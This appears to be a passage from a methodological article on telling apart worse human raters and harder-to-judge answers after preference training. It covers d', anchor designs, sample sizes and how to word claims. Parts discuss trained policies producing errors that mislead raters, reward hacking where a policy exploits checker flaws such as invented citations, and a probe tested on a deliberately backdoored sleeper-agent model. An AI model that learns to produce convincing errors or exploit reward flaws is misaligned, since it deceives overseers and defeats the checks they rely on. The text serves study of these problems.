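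### People checking claims about pictures

Pang and colleagues asked people to judge errors from before and after training. They used three versions of the image-and-text model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B: the base model, a version trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO to answer correctly, and DAPO-V, a version penalized more for a wrong answer if people usually miss the error. All three versions described the same images, and the researchers picked out "hallucinated" sentences, which the images contradicted or did not support. Ten people then judged 100 of these image–sentence pairs per version, without knowing which version had written each sentence.

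| Version | Hallucinations detected | Mean time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.0% | 12.39 s |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 13.15 s |
| DAPO-V | 77.2% | 11.84 s |

Plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correctness, lowered detection by 10 percentage points. The paper gives no margin of error. If the 100 pairs are a sample of each version's errors, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 6.7 points, so the fall may be due to chance. The 17-point gap between DAPO and DAPO-V is less likely to be due to chance.

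The detection rates also aren't enough to calculate d′. F rose from 0.30 to 0.40, which would lower d′ by 0.27 if H stayed the same. But H is unknown, because the researchers included only a few accurate sentences, to discourage participants from rejecting everything, and left those judgements out of the results. If participants also became more willing to accept accurate sentences from the DAPO version, d′ could have stayed the same or risen.

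The researchers prompted the model to describe each picture "boldly" and to make specific guesses about unclear details, so it produced errors that a more cautious prompt might have avoided. They also had to notice an error to include it, so the sample contains none of the errors they missed. If training produced more of those missed errors, the true fall in detection would be larger than 10 points.

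A change in the error mix (Section 3) may explain part of the fall. Pang and colleagues classed a separate set of questions as "obvious" or "elusive", according to how often and how quickly people spotted the error in each. Training raised LLaVA's accuracy from 53.4% to 80.6% on the obvious questions and from 32.7% to 56.8% on the elusive ones. The full dataset contains 1,114 obvious and 715 elusive questions. If these accuracies held for the full dataset, the wrong answers would divide as follows. The last column assumes that people catch 90% of errors on obvious questions and 40% on elusive ones.

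| Version | Wrong on obvious questions | Wrong on elusive questions | Elusive share | Detection expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 519 | 481 | 48% | 66% |
| DAPO | 216 | 309 | 59% | 61% |
| DAPO-V | 201 | 249 | 55% | 62% |

The share of elusive errors rises by 11 points after plain training, which would lower detection by about 5 points, or half the observed fall. The share also rises in the two other models that Pang and colleagues trained, from 48% to 60% and from 54% to 60%, though nobody rated those models' errors.

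However, the estimate fails for DAPO-V. Its mix is also more elusive than the base model's, so detection should have fallen slightly, but it rose from 70% to 77%. The mix may have been different in the sentences participants judged, since those came from free descriptions, while the classes describe questions. Or DAPO-V's errors may have become easier to spot within each class. In that case, DAPO's errors may also have changed in ways that the mix does not capture.

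As in the example in Section 3, people may miss fewer errors despite the lower detection rate. The base model would give about 1,000 wrong answers to these questions and the DAPO version about 525. If people missed 30% of the first group and 40% of the second, as they did with the picture descriptions, missed errors would fall from 300 to 210.

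## Study designs that separate harder answers from worse raters

Between measurements, raters tire, learn the task, come to trust the model or leave the pool, and researchers may revise the instructions or the pay. These changes can lower d′, raise it or move only the threshold. To find out how much they contribute to a fall in d′, researchers have to show raters the same answers at both times, or show them both policies' answers at the same time.

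### Tiredness, practice and trust

In experiments published from 1948 onwards, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief, rare targets miss more of them after about half an hour. A telephone call or a half-hour break could restore their performance, but urging them to pay attention could not. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to ask whether this "vigilance decrement" comes from a fall in d′ or a change in the threshold. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the results. Observers consistently become more reluctant to report a target, but the evidence on sensitivity is mixed. Swets, one of the theory's developers, concluded in the 1970s that most tasks caused no loss of d′, and that when the loss was statistically significant, it was about 20%. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss in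 the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. A 20% loss would lower the baseline rater's d′ from 1.5 to 1.2, half of the fall to 0.9.

Some of the reported losses may be artefacts, because observers in these experiments raise very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter threshold should lower hits and false alarms together, but a false-alarm rate of zero cannot fall. Only the hits decline, which lowers the calculated d′.

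Answer checking has the same problem when raters approve almost every right answer. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 3 approves 99% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, then becomes more lenient and approves 99.9% and 50%. The true d′ is still about 3. But in a study with 100 answers of each kind, this rater will probably approve all 100 right ones. With the usual correction for extreme rates, the measured d′ falls from 2.84 to 2.58.

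Observers may also stop attending for a while. Klein and Feltmate describe a large dataset that appeared to show lost sensitivity, but when researchers modelled sensitivity and lapses separately, they found evidence for lapses instead. If the baseline rater approved a fifth of the answers without reading them, d′ would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, even though the rater judged the other answers as well as before. Some people do seem to give up partway. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowd worker who labelled photographs almost perfectly for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. The researchers were looking for workers whose accuracy changed, so this case is not typical.

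The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women. At the start of a session, the specialists recalled 4.66% of women for further tests. By the 200th woman without a break, they recalled 3.24%, and the time they spent on each woman had fallen from 74 to 55 seconds. The specialists still found about as many cancers as at the start and raised fewer false alarms. The signal detection analysis showed a stricter threshold for recall and no corresponding change in d′.

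If raters look for errors as these specialists look for cancer, they will reject fewer answers as a session goes on. H and F will both rise, so c will fall and d′ will stay the same. This kind of tiredness would make raters look lenient but would not explain a fall in sensitivity.

Practice can raise d′. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with and without an automated aid, and their sensitivity improved from the first unaided block to the second. Practice could therefore hide part of a fall in d′ that has another cause. People who did not know the aid's false-alarm rate also changed their own response bias when that rate changed. Raters might similarly change their response bias when a policy's error rate changes.

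Trust in a model can grow with use. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), trust in a writing assistant rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Participants were rating the system rather than its individual answers, so these results don't show whether d′ changed. Growing trust would probably lower the threshold for approval, and it could also lower d′ if people stopped checking answers. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, encouraging distrust of a mock AI's wrong advice did not improve performance, so making people suspicious is not an obvious remedy.

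A pool of raters can also shift together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of language models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in pairs that did not include the model left only 0.19 points a month. The votes have no gold labels, so d′ cannot be calculated from them. The unchanged models were also answering new questions, so the rise could partly reflect harder questions.

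Working conditions might have a similar effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that prolonged stress could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging over raters would not remove the bias. They have not yet tested this. They also note that preference datasets seldom record how long raters had worked, when they took breaks or what they had seen before, which makes such changes hard to find afterwards. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in annotators' labels among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

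### A judge that changed while the texts stayed the same

Researchers can test a language model on exactly the same texts before and after training, with no risk that memory of the first test carries over. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this with six open models. The models were the judges, classifying German chat messages, newspaper article segments and textbook chapter summaries as written by a person or an AI.

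Laubrock compared each raw model with its post-trained version, which developers make by training the raw model to imitate example answers and then, usually, applying preference training and reinforcement learning. Laubrock calculated d′ from how strongly a model leaned towards "AI" for each text, so the result does not depend on a threshold. After post-training, d′ was lower in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average fall across the six model families was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Both versions judged the same texts with the same prompt, so the fall must come from a change in the judge.

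The models' internal states still contained the information needed to tell human from AI texts. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these states, and they separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers reflected little of this information even before post-training. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B's d′ on the summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68, but many of the other models started close to zero and ended below it, which means they leaned towards "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts.

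Preference training mostly did not cause the fall in sensitivity (d′). For some models, the developers had released a copy after each stage of training, so the fall can be traced to a stage. On the summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 when it learned to imitate example answers, and ended at −0.44 after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at the imitation stage and then stayed near zero. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception on the chats, where its d′ fell only at the preference stage.

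The direction of the change also depended on the task and the wording. The average fall across three versions of the prompt was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three. Several models improved after post-training when they judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true.

Changing only the answers can lower d′, as in Zhou's experiment in Section 3, and so can changing only the judge, as Laubrock did. A study therefore has to measure the two effects separately. But Laubrock's result is not evidence that people get worse at judging, because training altered those judges directly, while human raters only read what a trained model writes.

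### The anchor design

For human raters, researchers can keep the material constant with anchor items. Before preference training, they draw a random sample of the old policy's right and wrong answers, settle the gold labels and have raters judge the answers. After training, raters judge these answers again, mixed at random with the new policy's answers. The instructions, time limit and tools stay the same, and nobody tells the raters which answers are old.

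*Who Drifted* (2026) uses this design to monitor language models that serve as judges. At regular intervals, the judge scores an item from a fixed set of human-labeled anchors. These anchors stay the same when the system under evaluation changes, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

With anchors, the total change in d′ splits into two parts:

total change = [new answers, later − old answers, later] + [old answers, later − old answers, earlier]

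The equation always holds because the score for old answers at the later time is added once and subtracted once. The first bracket compares two sets of answers judged by the same raters at the same time. The second compares the raters at two times on the same answers.

Suppose raters have a d′ of 1.5 on the old answers before training, and afterwards 1.3 on the same answers and 0.9 on the new ones.

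| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| New answers | – | 0.9 |

Then

0.9 − 1.5 = (0.9 − 1.3) + (1.3 − 1.5)

−0.6 = −0.4 − 0.2

The raters account for 0.2 of the fall in sensitivity and the answers for 0.4. The same subtraction works for c, z(H) and z(F), so researchers can also check whether the raters' threshold moved on the old answers.

Many studies already collect something close to anchors. In *DARC* (2026), about one item in ten was a quality check, either an attention check or a "gold" item that tested whether raters scored as the instructions required. Gold items can serve as anchors if researchers reuse them and include both right and wrong answers. But researchers often exclude raters who do badly on gold items, as *DARC* did. If they then measure change on those same items, the remaining raters will look more stable than they are, so researchers need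 separate items for excluding raters and for measuring change.

### How anchors can mislead

Raters may remember the anchors. In the example, if memory raises the later score on old answers from 1.3 to 1.5, the raters' share of the fall drops to 0 and the answers' share rises to 0.6, which hides a real decline in the raters' sensitivity. To prevent this, researchers can randomly split the anchors in half. Half of the raters judge the first half before training and the second half afterwards, and the other raters do the reverse. Every anchor is then judged at both times, but no rater sees the same one twice.

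If a rater judges an item twice, a different verdict is weak evidence of drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, included hidden repeats in its labelling task. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. One of them also labelled a larger share of recent items "annoying" in one batch than in an earlier batch from a different day (10.0%, up from 5.6%), though the share stayed flat within each batch. Researchers should therefore spread anchors over all days of a study, since anchors from a single day could miss such a jump.

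Anchors may also differ from the answers that matter. Researchers prefer items with undisputed gold labels, and undisputed errors are often obvious, so raters could lose much of their ability to catch subtle errors and still do well on the anchors. Gold labels can also go out of date, as when an answer names the holder of an office. A random sample of the old policy's answers is safer than a hand-picked one. In a long project, researchers can replace some anchors each period and keep the rest, so that consecutive periods always share items.

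The hardest problem arises when raters get worse only on the new kind of error. The blank cell in the earlier table is the score that the raters, as they were before training, would have had on the new answers. Nobody can measure it directly, because those answers did not exist yet. But the split depends on it:

| Missing score | Raters' loss on old answers | Raters' loss on new answers | Loss from the answers, for the original raters |
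|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both rows give the same three measured scores, 1.5, 1.3 and 0.9. In the second row, the raters lost more sensitivity on the new answers than on the old ones, and the equation wrongly counts the extra 0.2 as an effect of harder answers. This could easily happen if raters stopped looking up citations. They would lose little sensitivity on old answers whose errors are contradictions, but a lot on new answers whose errors are invented sources.

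Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data of a model used to judge whether text was written by AI. The model then got better at recognising AI text in newspaper segments and textbook summaries but worse on the chats, where it tended to give the wrong answer. A researcher who used newspaper segments as anchors would have concluded that the judge had improved.

### Interleaving, fresh raters and matched questions

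Researchers who only want to know whether the new answers are harder to judge don't need an earlier measurement. They can mix the two policies' answers at random within one session, without telling raters which policy wrote which. Tiredness, practice, changes in pay and turnover then affect the ratings of both policies' answers about equally.

Interleaving also controls the threshold. Landy points out that observers can't use a different threshold for each kind of stimulus when the kinds are mixed and indistinguishable to them. If raters approve more of the new policy's wrong answers under these conditions, the cause must be the answers. This argument fails if raters can recognize the policy by its style, for instance because only the new one uses headings. Researchers can give all answers the same format, and afterwards ask raters to guess which policy wrote each of a few answers. If the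 guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

Random order matters because one answer can affect how raters judge the next. When the mock AI's advice in *Interacting with fallible AI* got worse, people trusted it less, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. A long run of poor answers from the old policy could likewise make raters warier of the new one. Researchers can also test for an order effect by having two raters judge the same items in opposite orders. Two specialists did this with each batch in part of the screening data that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed. Both recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, so the order of the cases did not cause the decline.

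Interleaving old and new answers can't show whether the raters are worse than they were a year ago. If their sensitivity is 1.3 on the old answers and 0.9 on the new ones, the gap of 0.4 comes from the answers. If the raters have also lost 0.2 over the year, researchers can detect that only by comparing the 1.3 with an earlier measurement on the same old answers.

In another design, researchers recruit fresh raters and randomly assign each to one policy. These raters aren't tired from earlier sessions, have no earlier anchors to remember, and can't be influenced by the other policy's answers. However, the groups may differ by chance, and each may adapt to its own policy. Raters who see mostly convincing answers might relax their threshold, as the people searching for mines adjusted to the aid. The difference between the groups would then include the raters' reaction to the policy. Researchers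 may want to include that reaction, because people who use a trained model usually see only its answers.

Fresh raters can also help fill the blank cell. Suppose new recruits judge both sets of answers at the later time and score 1.5 on the old ones, just as the original raters did at first. Their score on the new answers is a reasonable estimate of the missing score. If it is 1.1, the experienced raters' scores fell equally on both sets, and if it is 1.3, they fell more on the new kind of error. If the recruits don't score about 1.5 on the old answers, they are a poor substitute for the original raters.

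Matching on questions, as Wen and colleagues did, keeps differences in question difficulty from affecting the comparison. On its own, it doesn't control for changes in the raters, since someone who judges the old answers in March and the new ones in June may have changed in between. It also doesn't solve the problem from Section 3 that a policy can stop giving obviously wrong answers to a question but still give subtly wrong ones.

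| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items judged at both times | A general change in the raters as the cause of the whole fall | Memory, unrepresentative anchors, decline only on new errors |
| Both policies' answers interleaved blind | Changes over time that affect both policies' answers alike | Whether the raters have changed since an earlier study |
| Fresh raters randomised to policies | Fatigue from earlier sessions, memory, influence of the other policy's answers | Chance differences between groups, adaptation to one policy |
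| Matched questions | A change in which questions the answers come from | Any change in the raters, a new error mix within a question |

These designs work well together. If researchers scored a sample of the old answers before training, they can mix those answers with the new ones afterwards, which gives them anchors and a blind comparison in one session. A small group of fresh raters can then judge the same set.

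### How many answers a study needs

All these comparisons subtract one d′ from another, so they need more data than a single d′. If raters approve a proportion p of n answers and the verdicts are independent, the variance of p is p(1 − p)/n. To convert this to the z scale, divide it by φ(z(p))², where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Where the curve is low, a small change in p is a large change in z. Adding the terms for right and wrong answers gives the standard error of d′:

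SE² = H(1 − H) / [n_right × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_wrong × φ(z(F))²]

For the baseline rater, with an H of 0.773, an F of 0.227 and 100 answers of each kind, H and F each contribute about 0.019 to the variance of d′. The standard error of d′ is then √0.039, or about 0.20. If F rises to 0.440 on the new answers and H stays the same, d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the new value has a standard error of about 0.19. The standard error of the fall is √(0.20² + 0.19²), or about 0.27. The fall of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 1.13, so the study can show that d′ fell but can't estimate the size of the fall precisely.

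The two shares of the fall are even harder to estimate. If all verdicts are independent, each share also has a standard error of about 0.27. The raters' share of 0.2 could be anything from a gain of 0.34 to a loss of 0.74, and the answers' share of 0.4 could be zero. The errors are also linked, because if the later score on the old answers is too high by chance, the raters' share will look too small and the answers' share too large.

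Using the same anchors at both times makes the estimate of the raters' share more precise, because an unusually convincing answer affects both scores. For the baseline rater, the answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the rater's own noise is 0.6, so two verdicts on the same answer correlate at about 0.4. The standard error of the raters' share then falls from 0.27 to 0.21. A study would need about 450 right and 450 wrong anchors to bring it down to 0.10, which would put a loss of 0.2 two standard errors from zero.

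Repeated verdicts on the same answers have a cost as well, because they add less information than verdicts on different ones. If m raters judge each answer and their verdicts correlate at 0.4, the variance is 1 + 0.4(m − 1) times what it would be for the same number of verdicts on separate answers. For the fall from 1.5 to 0.9, the standard error changes as follows:

| Right answers and wrong answers, each | Raters per answer | Verdicts of each kind | Standard error of the fall |
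|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.12 |

With only 20 answers of each kind, a fall of 0.6 in sensitivity is no longer statistically significant. Researchers who can pay for 500 verdicts on each kind do better to spread them over more answers than to have the same answers judged repeatedly, if they can also afford the extra gold labels.

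Lie-detection experiments, where senders vary more than judges (Section 2), have the same problem. Levine et al. (2022) used data from 50 people who judged one another's statements to simulate thousands of small experiments, and found that the stability of the results depended more on the number of judgements than on the number of judges.

The analysis also has to account for repeated raters, because a lenient rater is more likely to approve any answer they see. Most of this effect cancels if each rater judges both policies' answers, but it stays in the comparison if each rater judges only one policy's. A model that estimates raters and answers together, like the one Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend, accounts for both repeated raters and repeated answers. A simpler option is to calculate the change in d′ for each rater and use the spread of these changes to find the standard error, though this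 accounts only for differences between raters and needs enough verdicts from each of them. Laubrock did something similar with the 18 comparisons, which came from only six model families, by using one average per family in the main test.

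## How to word and interpret a fall in sensitivity

Researchers could make at least six different claims about a fall in d′ from 1.5 to 0.9 after preference training. Approval rates support only the first claim in the table.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Raters discriminated less well on the trained policy's answers | H and F for both policies' answers | A rise in F, or a fall in percent correct |
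| The wrong answers became harder for these raters | A higher F when the same raters judge both policies' answers, blinded and interleaved | Matched questions that raters judged months apart |
| The answers became harder for judges in general | A lower d′ for several reference judges that rely on different cues | One language model that usually agrees with the raters |
| The raters got worse | A lower d′ on anchor items | A lower d′ on new answers |
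| Training caused the change | Policies that differ only in the training | Models that also differ in size or data |
| The model deceives people | Evidence about what the model represents or aims at | Any value of H, F or d′ |

The first claim is the safest, because it is true whether the answers or the raters changed. The second is ambiguous, because it is also true of a policy that only fixed its obvious errors (Section 3). Researchers who mean that the errors became more convincing should say so and sample several answers to each question to show that the obvious errors didn't simply disappear.

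For a claim about judges in general, the number of judges matters less than how much they differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging suppresses individual judges' errors but cannot expose an error they all share. Two judges may also disagree about the direction of a change. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of how reasoning models revise their work, experts labelled 60 sentences from before and after training, and the labels from one of two language-model judges showed the opposite trend to the experts' labels.

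A claim about the effects of training should specify the procedure, because "RLHF" covers many. Wen and colleagues compared a policy with its own earlier version, so something in the training did change the answers, but in their reading task the reward model could not see the passage. In their critique, Chandna and colleagues make this point well but overstate their own result. They write that fixing the setup "completely reverses the results of the paper", although they reran only one of the three rewards and asked nobody to rate the new answers.

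"Deceives" suggests that the model treats its answer as wrong and gives it anyway. Wen and colleagues applied a probe (Section 6) to the internal states of their programming policy. The same method almost perfectly detects flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write bad code when a trigger appears, but on the programming policy it did little better than guessing. This result doesn't support a claim of deception, though it doesn't rule deception out, because the probe may depend on something peculiar to sleeper agents. The reading policy had seldom seen enough of the passage to determine whether its answer was right. "Mislead", the word in the paper's title, fairly describes the effect on raters. The paper calls that effect "unintended", but this refers to the developers' intentions and doesn't settle what the model was doing.

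### Four published sentences, revised

| Source | Published wording | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, heading | "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate" | Raters misjudged 48.2% of the answers the policy gave after RLHF and 40.8% of those it gave before. |
| Wen and colleagues, abstract | "our subjects' false positive rate increases by 24.1% on QuALITY" | On questions both policies got wrong, raters approved 65.1% of the later answers and 41.0% of the earlier ones. |
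| Zhu and colleagues, heading | "Preference optimization masks errors harder to detect" | Of Tulu's wrong GSM8K answers that looked right without the working, raters who saw the working caught 72% before DPO and 60% after. |
| Pang and colleagues, abstract | "reward optimization can produce outputs whose errors are harder for humans to detect" | In some studies, people missed a larger share of the errors that remained after training. |

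The first revision uses the figures for the general reading reward. It no longer implies that people would now also do worse on the old answers.

The second revision shows that the increase is in percentage points. The abstract's "by 24.1%" could be misread as a relative increase, from 41.0% to 50.9%, but the relative increase was 59%. The revision also makes clear that the comparison covers only questions that both policies got wrong.

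In the third, "masks" implies that training hid the signs of error, but training may instead have fixed the most obvious errors. The revision reports only what the raters did. It also names the model and the problems, which matters because d′ rose on the harder MATH500 problems.

The fourth sentence summarises earlier evidence and is already cautiously worded. The revision adds "share" and "remained", because people can miss a larger share of the errors and still miss fewer in total (see Section 3).

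None of these revisions contains the claim that sensitivity fell, because none includes H. Some published wording needs almost no change. Zhou and colleagues write that "weak generators produce errors that are easier to detect", which describes the errors. They tested this with fifteen checkers and would only need to add that these were language models.

### What a report should contain

With the figures from the example in Section 6, a complete sentence might read:

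> Twenty programmers judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They were worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones when the trained policy had written them (d′ 0.9) than when the initial policy had (d′ 1.5). The difference was 0.6 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.13).

A reader can see from this that the result might not hold for programmers with an hour and a full test suite. The rest of the report should give:

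- H and F for each policy's answers, with intervals and the number of answers behind each. With 100 wrong answers, an F of 0.44 has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.54.
- The definitions of a hit and of c, since papers differ on both.
- How many people rated, how the researchers recruited and screened them, and how many they dropped.
- Who rated which answers, on what dates, in what order and with what breaks.
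- The time limit, the tools and the source of the gold labels.
- Whether raters knew which policy wrote an answer, and whether they could guess.
- How the researchers matched questions, how many answers they took per question, and how many answers each policy got wrong.
- The raters' d′ on anchor items at each time, or a statement that the study had none.
- What the training rewarded, what information the reward model had, and how many training runs there were.

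Existing templates cover part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for the number of experts in a human baseline, how long they had and which tools they could use. The checklist in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, counts participants as documented if a paper gives the annotation platform and the number of participants. Those two details aren't enough to interpret a change in sensitivity, because they don't show whether the same people rated both sets of answers.

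The dates and order of judgements are easy to record during a study but hard to reconstruct later. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants practised on five questions with example ratings, then each made 620 blinded judgements in an order that spread any fatigue evenly over the models. The paper gives the duration as two to four weeks in one place and as 15 to 60 days, by participants' own accounts, in another. A timestamp on each judgement would have shown how long the work took and let readers look for a decline over time.

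If several people judge each answer, researchers should also report how they combined the verdicts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset in which two experts judged each item and disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "majority" verdict on about half the items depended on the tie-breaking rule.

*Inherited, Not Invented* shows why a report should give H and F as well as d′ and c. The paper treats words such as "Wait" in a model's reasoning as an alarm that should go off after an error. Over training, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.24) and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24, so the paper calls the alarm more sensitive but also more liberal. Converted back into rates, these values show that H, the rate of alarms after errors, rose from about 57% to 78%, while F, the rate after error-free steps, rose only from about 35% to 38%. A reader who saw only the fall in c might expect a much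 larger rise in false alarms.

### What to do about worse raters or harder answers

If anchor items show that the raters got worse, a developer can rest, retrain or replace them, and then check whether d′ on the anchors recovers. If the answers became harder to judge, none of these remedies will bring d′ back to 1.5, because rested or newly hired raters will find the answers just as hard. In that case, the developer needs to give the raters more time or better tools, or change the reward used to train the policy.

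Adding raters also helps much more when the rater has become more erratic and more lenient (case B in Section 2) than when the wrong answers have become more convincing (case A), although d′ was 0.9 in both cases. If several such raters judge each answer independently and the developer averages their readings of the evidence, σ_rater shrinks but the answers stay the same.

| | One rater | Five raters | Very many raters |
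|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: more convincing wrong answers | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Case B: more erratic raters | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.88 |

Five raters nearly restore the original d′ in case B, but no number of raters does in case A. A developer who pays for five times as many verdicts without first finding the cause of the fall may therefore waste most of the money.

Better tools have to give raters new evidence. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, language-model raters were helped by notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim. The researchers also reworded a model's least confident answers to sound unsure, so that raters would trust them less. The gains were usually below 0.02 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. Making every answer sound unsure often worked at least as well, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong.

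Pang and colleagues changed the training reward instead, with larger penalties for errors that people usually miss (Section 5). The penalty for a wrong answer had a weight of 0.2 if one person in five had missed the error in that question, and 0.8 if four in five had. The training algorithm raised all the penalties whenever the policy made too many hard-to-spot errors. Across three models, accuracy on questions with hard-to-spot errors was 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points higher than after training on correctness alone. However, if the raters who set the weights were tired or careless, the training would put the larger penalties on the wrong questions.

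### Why "harder answers" is no reassurance

Developers often use raters' verdicts to train the next policy, and a wrong approval does the same damage there whether the rater was careless or the answer was persuasive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for reinforcement learning in which a policy gives several answers to a question and each receives a reward of 1 or 0. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ_reward the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

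dp/dt = −η × (J / σ_reward) × p²(1 − p)², where J = H − F

Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at J = 0 when they added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to program.

J is 0.773 − 0.227 = 0.546 for the baseline rater and 0.773 − 0.440 = 0.333 after d′ falls to 0.9, in both case A and case B. The theory implies that late in training the policy would need about 1.6 times as many steps to reach the same low error rate, but it assumes that training can run indefinitely. According to *Checking the Checkers*, even random errors lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed budget and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

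The experiment with human raters gives more worrying values. When half the answers are right, J equals 1 minus twice the error rate. On the reading task, J therefore fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 under the general reward, and from about 0.14 to −0.17 under the task-specific one. The theory predicts that if a developer had used the verdicts with negative J directly as rewards, the next policy would have become less accurate, however careful the raters were.

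A developer might not notice that preference labels have become unreliable. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved, yet the reward models' accuracy on pairs of answers, which is the usual test, hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, choosing answers by reward was no better than choosing at random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising.

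Harder answers can do even more damage than erratic raters with the same H and F, because F is an average over all wrong answers and doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. An F of 0.44 could mean that raters approve every kind of wrong answer 44% of the time, or that they always approve one kind, which makes up 44% of the wrong answers, and never approve the rest. In the second case, if H is 0.773, raters approve that kind more often than right answers, so a policy that finds it is rewarded for producing more of it.

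*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. In one test from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, training collapsed when the checker always approved wrong answers containing the word "python". When it approved them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy no longer exploited the flaw.

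Real checkers may be less dangerous than this artificial one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on weak sets of unit tests that still separated correct programs from incorrect ones on average, and incorrect programs did not become more common. But in one run, nearly half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

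Raters can create the same problem without any change in the answers. If they all stop looking up citations, they will approve most answers with invented sources, and the policy can learn to invent more. Before training on new labels, developers should calculate F separately for each kind of error they can identify. If raters approve invented quotations more often than right answers, the next policy is likely to learn to invent quotations, even when J is positive overall.
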